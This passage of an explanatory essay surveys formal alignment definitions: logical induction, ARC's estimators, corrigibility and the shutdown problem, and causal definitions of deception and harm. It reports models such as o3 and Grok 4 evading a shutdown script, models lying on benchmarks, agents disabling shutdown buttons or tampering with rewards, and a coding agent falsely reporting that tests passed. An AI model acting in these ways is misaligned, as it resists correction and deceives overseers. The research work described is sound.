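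The 17 properties also can't all hold together. One of them, proposed by the logician Haim Gaifman, is that a reasoner who has seen every example of a true general statement, such as "every number has property X", should end up certain of it. No computable method can have this property and also become consistent in the long run. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) explains a closely related conflict. If a set of probabilities gives 1 to exactly the true statements of arithmetic, then a formula that defined those probabilities would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that, so no program can compute the probabilities either. The paper then tries requiring certainty only about what is provable, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

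Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's property and asked for a process that improves over time. Each day, a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A slow theorem-prover publishes proofs, and traders buy and sell at the posted prices. Each day, we value each trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to the statements that the theorems published so far allow. A trader *exploits* the market if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader whose strategy is computable in polynomial time exploits the market.

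Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof comes out on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By the end of day 9 she has spent $4.50 on nine shares and could lose all of it. On day 10 her ten shares, bought for $5, become worth $10. She makes another 50 cents every day after that, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If "the digit is a 3" and "the digit is a 7" both cost 60 cents, she can sell one share of each and collect $1.20 in total. She will pay out at most $1, because the digit can't be both.

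This is de Finetti's betting argument with the opponents limited to efficient strategies. De Finetti's opponent could use any logical fact, so only someone who already knew all of logic and mathematics was safe. Safety against efficient opponents is achievable, which Garrabrant and colleagues proved by constructing an algorithm. The algorithm lists all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one big trader, with smaller shares for those further down the list. If any of them could exploit the market, the big trader could too. On day n, the algorithm sets prices at which the big trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the facts turn out. These daily limits add up to $1, so the big trader never makes more than that in total.

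Such prices exist only because the rules forbid traders to react abruptly to a small change in price. Consider a sentence that says "my price is below 50 cents". Everyone should buy it if its price is below 50 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise. But if a trader's orders change smoothly from buying at low prices to selling at high ones, there must be some price at which the trader does neither.

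Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet two items on their list, computability and resistance to exploitation. They proved that versions of ten others follow, including these:

- Each price settles down. If one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The final prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a price of $1.
- Prices run ahead of proofs. Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of theorems that take longer and longer to prove. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof is still centuries away.
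- If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- The reasoner comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current prices, and trusts its future prices more than its present ones.

This one condition produces so many of the properties people had asked for separately that it is the most fruitful of the alignment definitions so far. Researchers have also found uses for it outside pure logic. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers programs that decide whether to cooperate by trying to prove something about each other's code. A logical inductor, meaning any reasoner that meets the criterion, could give a probability that the other program will cooperate while the search for a proof continues.

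But the criterion doesn't single out one set of probabilities. A reasoner fails it only if someone betting against the reasoner can win unlimited amounts, so we could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers and it would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays above, say, 99 cents. If a program could, we could determine whether any statement was provable by checking its price after that day, and no program can determine that for every statement.

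The limit on the traders' computing time is another free choice. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, notes that polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition. A stricter limit gives a faster but less perceptive reasoner. Definitions of randomness had the same problem, since the informal concept didn't specify how much computing power the tester should have.

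Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm is impractical, with "abysmal" running time, and that it can't decide which questions are worth thinking about. They claim only that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning about logical facts, and that claim seems right.

### Explanations that have to beat sampling

We can give each possible value of an unknown digit of π a 10% chance without explaining where the digit comes from. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wanted a formal definition of an explanation, in particular of why a neural network behaves as it does. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a motivating example in which a model predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict that everything will look fine, even though it has the information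 that the picture is false. If we could explain why the picture normally looks fine, we might be able to tell when it looks fine for a different reason.

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed starting from a habit of informal reasoning they called the presumption of independence. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. For example, half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2 and a third by 3, so we guess that a sixth are divisible by both, which is correct. The same reasoning suggests that an eighth are divisible by both 2 and 4, but the right answer is a quarter, because every multiple of 4 is even. Pointing this out is an argument that should change our estimate, even if it doesn't fully prove the answer.

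"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" describes a *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a quantity and a collection of heuristic arguments and returns an estimate. The paper lists properties the algorithm should have. For instance, its estimate for X + Y should be the sum of its estimates for X and Y, and given a proof that a quantity is positive, its estimate shouldn't be negative. Later work added that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it could then correct them.

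The researchers knew of no estimator that had all the properties on the 2022 list. It was also hard to say which arguments an estimator should accept. Someone who wants a high estimate can offer only arguments about relationships that raise it, and each argument may be sound by itself. The list described what researchers wanted from an estimator but gave them little way to measure their progress.

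The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a measurable target, the *matching sampling principle*, which is stated in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to sample, which means running many random inputs through it and averaging the results. The principle is that for any type of network and any degree of precision, there should be a "mechanistic" method that does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks of that type. A mechanistic method works from the network's weights and doesn't assume that the network will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones.

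For example, suppose a single artificial neuron receives a number x from a standard bell curve and outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. We can calculate that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

ARC admits that it has no clear definition of a mechanistic method, and explains the idea with an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and get 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, for a total of 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. In the mechanistic method, we start by presuming that the scores are like independent coin tosses with an average of 0. We then learn nothing about the other scores from the 1,000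 we checked, so we divide by the full count and get 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the scores do behave like coin tosses, the true average is probably within about 0.00003 of 0 and the second estimate is far better, but if they don't, the second estimate could be terrible. ARC answers that there must then be a structural reason for the failure, which we could give to the estimator as advice.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached the target for one kind of network, which has random weights and connects each layer fully to the next. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. It describes each distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first few give the neurons' averages and how the neurons vary together, and the higher ones measure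 how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

For networks with a fixed number of layers, they proved that sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε, where n is the number of neurons in a layer, while their best method needs time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers polynomial neurons and errors that shrink fast enough as n grows. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation for both methods, their method's squared error was around 1/1,000 of sampling's with two hidden layers, and between 1/100 and 1/10 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of their method did worse than sampling.

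The method did especially well on rare events, which matter most for safety. A sample of 5,000 runs will almost certainly miss something that happens once in a million runs. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to detect, with a typical error below 30%.

This is much like Shannon's reliance on his coding theorems. People who disagree about what an explanation is can agree on whether an estimate was accurate and how long it took. But the new target is less demanding than the old list. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm will use it, not a person. *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability,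 the study of how networks work internally. If so, many different methods could meet the definition, and a reader who wanted to understand the network might learn nothing from any of them.

Random networks also have no learned behaviour to explain. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks still to be addressed. Wu and colleagues expect that methods for trained networks will need access to the history of their training. One reason is that, as most cryptographers believe, a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn from its code anything they couldn't learn by running it. If a trained network's workings could be obscured in the same way, we would have to record them as they formed during training.

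According to its recent account, ARC has mostly set aside the original camera problem, and nobody has managed to state the idea of detecting good results produced "for the wrong reasons" as a precise conjecture. But *Returning to ARC*, written by the center's returning executive director, still describes the center's goal as finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and address misalignment.

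### Why indifference to the button isn't enough

A corrigible AI, roughly, is one that lets people correct it or turn it off. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the standard list of requirements in 2015. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates them, a corrigible agent should:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
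- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down makes it indifferent to its shutdown button only if the reward exactly equals the value of its task. Suppose a robot's task is worth 10 to it, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 0, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 5 and disabling it has a value of 10, so the robot disables it. If shutdown is worth 12, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 11 and pressing it has a value of 12, so the robot presses it. If shutdown is worth 10, all three options have the same value.

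The robot's reward for being shut down therefore has to match whatever it would have got by carrying on. But then the robot acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose testing the button's wiring would take time and reduce the value of the task from 10 to 9. The matching reward also falls to 9, so testing is worth 9 whether or not anyone presses the button, while not testing is worth 10. The robot therefore skips the test and lets the wiring deteriorate. If it can use the wire to improve its work and get 11, it will pull the wire out. It has no motive to resist shutdown as such, but it fails the third requirement, and it would fail the fourth if building a successor without a button took slightly fewer resources.

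### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether any agent with ordinary preferences could do better. In his narrower version of the problem, the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed, and that the probability of shutdown is 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Trying to prevent the press is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and trying to cause it is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The agent therefore tries to prevent the shutdown. If we swap the 10 and the 4, it tries to cause the shutdown.

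Thornley's first theorem establishes this without numerical utilities. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind it, most of them familiar, such as that preferences are transitive and that a higher chance of a better result is better. The most contentious is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Thornley's other theorems suggest that competent agents will often have a preference one way or the other, and that more patient agents will give up more to control the button.

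An agent could avoid this problem by having no preference, but a small improvement to one option would end its indifference. Suppose a robot is indifferent between collecting 5 coins in a two-hour run and 8 coins in a five-hour run. If we add a ninth coin to the longer run, the robot prefers nine coins to eight, so by transitivity it prefers the longer run to the shorter one and has a reason to protect itself.

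Thornley's proposed solution drops the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. His agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers nine coins to eight in a five-hour run, but no number of coins makes it prefer a five-hour run to a two-hour one.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. They measured neutrality as the Shannon entropy of the probabilities of the different run lengths, so an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths scores the maximum of 1 bit. They measured usefulness by comparing the number of coins the agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Their agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

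Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness ignores what an agent loses by not choosing the longer run. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run ten. An agent that always chooses the long run collects ten coins, while a neutral agent that chooses each run equally often collects 5.5 on average. Both are perfectly useful by this measure, because each collects everything available in the time it has. We can make the neutral agent's loss as large as we like by making the long run more valuable. Cullen and colleagues recognise the difference. So the requirements can be met together in these small worlds only if "pursue its goals competently" doesn't include giving itself more time when that would help.

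### What if the agent understands the request?

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem describes the case people worry about, because there somebody has asked the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's preferences in two ways. The agent may care about respecting the request itself, which violates the theorem's assumption that interfering with the button doesn't matter to the agent, or it may treat the request as evidence.

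Suppose an agent assigns its plan a 99% chance of a result worth 10 and a 1% chance of a disaster worth −500. The plan's expected value is 4.9, compared with 0 for shutting down. Then a person asks the agent to stop. If people make this request in 90% of the cases that would end in disaster and 5% of the others, the probability of disaster rises from 1% to about 15%. The plan's expected value falls to about −68, so the agent chooses to shut down. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in 2016 and 2017.

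The calculation works only because the agent itself wants to avoid the disaster. An agent with entirely different goals would learn from the request that people dislike its plan, and might carry it out faster as a result. Thorstad replies that it is a strong assumption that an agent would be so unconcerned with human preferences, and that nobody has defended it well enough. This is a good reply to an argument that catastrophe is likely, but a less convincing reason to drop the stricter requirement, since people want a shutdown button partly in case they have given the agent the wrong values.

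Researchers disagree even about the wording of the requirements. Thornley forbids an agent from causing its own shutdown, but Thorstad drops this condition because we might want an agent to ask for shutdown when it is about to do great harm.

Experiments on language models also show that whether a model seems corrigible can depend on what counts as a request. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance. A model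 that keeps working after being told only that a shutdown will happen has perhaps not refused a request, and the 2015 list doesn't settle whether such a model is corrigible.

### Two further definitions

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) uses causal models to define a system as *shutdown instructable* if, roughly, it follows instructions to shut down and doesn't inappropriately influence the person who gives them. A system that obeys every instruction to shut down but flatters its overseer into never giving one would not qualify. Carey and Everitt proved that a shutdown instructable system shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user. The guarantee depends on a watchful overseer, because an obedient system can still cause harm if nobody tries to stop it. They distinguish this from *non-obstruction*, which means that turning the system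 on leaves people no worse off than leaving it off, for a range of goals they might have. A non-obstructive system could still ignore a pointless order to shut down, so the two definitions don't cover the same systems.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts with an impossibility result about a second, narrower list of five conditions from the 2015 paper. The list contains Thornley's three, but it counts preventing and causing a press of the shutdown button as separate conditions, and it adds that any agents the system builds must shut down too. Suppose that shutdown yields no reward from then on, and that the agent can tamper with its reward so that every later step yields more than twice the best ordinary reward. A patient agent that maximizes its total reward will prefer tampering to both honest work and shutdown. Nayebi proved that no single reward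 function meets all five conditions in every environment with options like these. The result assumes that the agent values the altered reward as if it were the original, whereas an agent that judged tampering by its present goals would see no gain in it.

Nayebi's solution keeps five objectives separate and ranks them: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that a higher objective always outweighs all those below it. For example, suppose that disobeying loses at least 1 point on deference and gains at most 10 points on the other objectives combined. If we multiply the deference score by 11, disobeying always lowers the total score. This is why the reward for the task must have an upper limit.

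Nayebi proved that such an agent is corrigible in a simple game with an off switch, and extended the guarantee to longer interactions in which the agent can create other agents. The proofs assume that the system has learned all five objectives with small errors and plans almost optimally. If training goes wrong and the system learns to subtract only half a point for disobedience, the penalty in the example comes to 5.5, which is less than a gain of 10 from disobeying. The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that an attacker has modified. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether a modified agent will ever violate the conditions, because that would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible.

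## Deception and harm: definitions built on causal models

Under the 2015 requirements for corrigibility, an AI system must not deceive its programmers, and Carey and Everitt proved that a shutdown instructable system avoids harming its user. Neither statement means much without definitions of deception and harm. Researchers have defined both using structural causal models and existing definitions of concepts such as agents and causes, so problems in those earlier definitions can carry over to the new ones.

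### Intending an outcome

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues proposed a definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. They started from a common definition in philosophy, that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't hold. To make this exact, they had to define intention and belief.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what would remove the agent's reason for acting. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway,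 he would still set the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew it would burn.

People can also act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and none of these reasons alone would persuade her. Under the full definition, the intended outcomes are therefore all the members of a smallest set that would together make the alternative just as good. Alice also starts to receive the charity's newsletter, but this outcome is not in the set.

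Guaranteeing an outcome means replacing an equation in the causal model, so this definition doesn't require deciding which event actually caused which. Ward and colleagues prove from it that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner allowed agents to intend outcomes that they didn't think they could influence.

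We usually can't inspect an agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version of their definition based on how the agent's behaviour changes when we change its environment. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent adapts optimally to such changes, but we can't expect a real system to do that.

### A bluff

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the 2023 definition as three conditions. A signaller S deceives a target T about a statement if

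1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the statement, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the statement.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

In their example, S is an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and knows its own strength. It either defends its position or retreats. T sees S's choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

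Suppose S always defends. T then learns nothing from seeing it defend, and does best not to attack, since nine armies in ten are strong. A weak army that defends gets 2 points, while one that retreats invites an attack and gets only 1, so it pays to bluff. The bluff meets all three conditions:

- If T were never going to attack, a weak army would get 3 points by retreating and would have no reason to bluff. So it intends to cause T's decision.
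- T acts as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that it was weak. So T believes that the army is strong, which is false.
- The army does not believe that it is strong.

The third condition holds because, by the behavioural definition, the army has no belief about its strength, even though it has just observed it. The army defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a liar who knows the truth from a speaker who doesn't care about it.

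The first condition is also looser than the philosophical definition, because it requires S to cause T's decision but not T's false belief. Suppose Tom wrongly thinks the pub is open. Sue knows it is closed but wants him out of the house, so she tells him truthfully that the rain has stopped, and he sets off. All three conditions hold for "the pub is open", although Sue did nothing to make Tom believe it. Some people would still call this deception.

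The definition is exact enough for a program to check. Sahbane and colleagues trained S with a program that tested each new policy in every possible situation and rejected deceptive ones. They compared this with an older method that removes S's influence over T during training. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the army game. In a second game, S could earn points only by influencing T's guess at a number, and one time in ten it could earn more by misleading T. S learned nothing under the older method because it had no influence over T, but it learned the best honest policy with the checking program. These games are tiny, and a program could not check every situation a language model might face.

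The 2023 definition also relies on Kenton and colleagues' account of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A frozen network that fails their test can't deceive anyone under the 2023 definition, however misleading its output.

### What a language model believes

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that we can find a language model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. We can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Researchers can, however, see everything that happens inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four standards for calling it a belief:

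- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when we rephrase a sentence. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write. If we alter the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should give worse advice about rain.

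Herrmann and Levinstein need several standards because each one alone is too easy to meet. Other researchers had trained a probe on a model's internal activity to separate true sentences from false ones. It was over 80% accurate on common facts, but none of the sentences contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Even a probe that handled negation might have detected what most Westerners believe rather than what is true, because the two coincide on almost any list of settled facts.

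This is explication in Carnap's sense. Herrmann and Levinstein want a concept that plays the role of belief and is useful to people who study models, and they admit that they require uniformity partly for the researchers' convenience. They also leave open whether any model has a representation that meets all four standards. Probes have found truth represented differently in plain and negated sentences about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

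### Several ways to measure deception

Benchmark designers have to choose a definition before this question is settled. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that contradicts one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. For example, they give the model a task that makes it convenient to answer falsely about whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020, then ask the same question neutrally. If the answers conflict, they count the first as a lie. They don't check for intent, but choose tasks, such as writing a press statement, where a false answer could plausibly mislead someone.

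Among the ten models listed, all now long out of date, rates of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The more durable finding is that models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were not more honest. A test that only compares answers with the truth would have confused knowledge with honesty.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for deception when nobody has given the model a reason to deceive. It uses questions about chains of linked items, some of which have a broken link. The model first answers a long question that depends on the broken link, then a shorter one that depends on the same link. The paper treats the shorter answer as the model's belief, so a conflict between the answers counts as deceptive behaviour. The conflict could also arise because the model got lost in the longer question, so the paper measures intention separately, by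 checking whether the model's errors on questions of equal size favour completing chains or breaking them. But such a bias is not an intention as Ward and colleagues define it, since the model might have a habit of saying yes.

*DecepEval* (2026) comes closer to Ward and colleagues' definition. Its 1,532 test cases come in neutral and induced versions, and the induced versions add something like pressure or an incentive. These additions increased deception in all nine frontier models tested. The comparison resembles their test in reverse, because it adds a reason to deceive instead of removing one. The benchmark also compares agents' observable behaviour with known facts about the task, which helps separate deception from incompetence.

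The survey *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three other approaches to strategic deception: reading the model's written reasoning, checking whether it does what it said it would, and probing its internal activity. According to the survey, strategic deception is harder to measure than false output because the researcher has to detect goal-directedness. Disagreement over how to define agency therefore leads to disagreement over which systems can deceive.

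Testing a lie detector requires cases in which we already know what the model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Four detectors had worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. On the 13 trained models, the three detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which read the written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had confirmed the beliefs in the same way. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

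*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that if we train a model to hide a belief well, we lose the evidence that it has the belief. The paper suggests using beliefs that affect more than what the model says, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the advice it gives, though even then the model may be playing a role.

### What the definitions of deception exclude

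The 2023 definition and Ren and colleagues' benchmark disagree about some simple cases:

| | 2023 definition | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A lie that nobody believes | not deception | a lie |
| A true statement meant to mislead | deception | not a lie |
| Silence meant to keep someone mistaken | deception | not a lie |
| A false statement whose effect doesn't matter to the speaker | not deception | a lie |

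In each row, the 2023 definition's verdict assumes that the listener's decision depends on the false belief, if there is one.

Ren and colleagues say openly that they don't measure omission, just as Shannon said openly that he excluded meaning. Shannon's exclusion didn't harm telegraph engineers, but an omission can harm an overseer as much as a lie can. Developers who train a model to do well on the benchmark could end up with one that evades questions, since the benchmark records evasion separately and doesn't count it as lying. Because the paper states this limit, developers at least know to test for evasion.

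Ward and colleagues also state that they define what lawyers call direct intent, which excludes side effects that the agent foresees but doesn't want. Suppose a coding agent skips the tests to save time, and its report template states that all tests passed. If the agent gains nothing from the user's belief, it has not deceived the user under the 2023 definition, but the user may still release broken software. A safety case that covers only intended deception therefore needs a separate argument about carelessness.

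### Harm compared with a default action

Harm can be defined without settling what a model believes. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the idea that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Half of the patients that treatment 1 doesn't cure also survive, so 80% survive with either treatment. But treatment 1 never kills anyone, which Richens and colleagues say is why doctors prefer it.

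To capture the difference, they compare what happens to each patient with what would have happened to the same patient under a default action, here no treatment. If U is the patient's utility, the expected harm of an action a is

E[max(0, U(default) − U(a))],

and the expected benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.1. It saves 80% of the half who would have died, so its benefit is 0.4.

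In both cases, benefit minus harm is 0.3, the increase in the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To avoid this, they subtract a multiple of the harm from the utility. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the benefit to symptoms by 2% and the expected harm by 90%.

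They also prove that no objective based only on actions and outcomes can reliably replace the counterfactual one. As long as the user cares enough about outcomes, some change in how the actions work will make any such objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains afterwards.

### Harm compared with a default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use the 2015 definition of actual causation and replace the default action with a default utility. By their definition, an action harms someone if

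1. the person ends up with less than the default utility;
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Both definitions can distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs and decides not to. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but hardly anyone would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues make not giving the clubs the default action, so Alice's action is the same as the default and the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at Bob's utility without the clubs, so he hasn't fallen below it and she hasn't harmed him.

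Richens and colleagues then add a robber. Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Bob's utility is 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if she leaves him alone without the clubs, and 1 if she leaves him alone with them. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, with the same default action as before, Alice still does no harm. Beckers and colleagues' definition counts Eve's robbery as harm only if the default utility is above 0. But then Bob's utility is below the default, and it would have been 1 if Alice had given him the clubs, so their definition implies that Alice harmed him too.

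Most people would agree with Richens and colleagues here. Halpern's appeal to normality might fix the other definition, since giving away golf clubs is unusual, but then people would have to agree on both a default and what is normal.

Beckers and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that a person asking about this patient wants to compare the drug with no drug. That is reasonable, but it means we need to know which answer makes sense before we can choose the default. The base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking had the same weakness. A company that may choose its own default can also make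 its product look harmless.

Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default. They suggest that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in America, where waiters expect tips and depend on them, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip.

The definitions also disagree about the two medical treatments. Suppose doctors could give either one, the default utility is survival, and a patient's responses to the two treatments are independent. 20% of patients die despite treatment 1, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients by Beckers and colleagues' definition. By the same calculation, treatment 2 also harms 16%. The definition therefore misses the difference that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture, unless we leave the other treatment out of the model.

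### Old disputes about causes

The choice of default is a new problem, but other problems carry over from actual causation. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the heart attack shows no harm. Under their definition, we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him and suppose that he had no heart attack. He then survives, so the heart attack correctly counts as harming him. Halpern dealt with Suzy, Billy and the bottle in the same way.

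Richens and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a drowning soldier. His officer could try to rescue him but doesn't, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, the soldier would have lived had the officer tried. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him by not trying, even though a rescue attempt would not have saved him.

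The two cases have almost the same equations, as do the antidote and forest fire cases. Richens and colleagues can give the intuitive answer in both by choosing which causal paths to include. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeler too much freedom, and want a principled way to choose the paths.

Their own definition depends on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, is slightly hurt. If the only alternative was to do nothing, he would have been hurt much more, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. If we add that option and believe him, the manufacturer's argument fails. The definition shows exactly what the two sides disagree about, but a court still has to decide which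 options to count.

### Harm that a trial can measure

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. A trial of treatment 2 would show that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% with it. These figures are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2. We get 0.1 by assuming that the patients whom the treatment kills were as likely as others to recover untreated. A trial of treatment 1 would give the same two survival rates, so we can distinguish the treatments only if we know how they work.

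Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add that comparing treatments by how many patients they make worse off can lead in a circle. They imagine two tuberculosis trials, one comparing strong antibiotics with no treatment and the other comparing weak antibiotics with strong ones. There are six possible outcomes, scored from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects:

| | Outcomes |
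|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

No matter how the outcomes match up across patients, at least half do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But combining the two trials shows that at least two thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. The average score is 3.5 for all three options.

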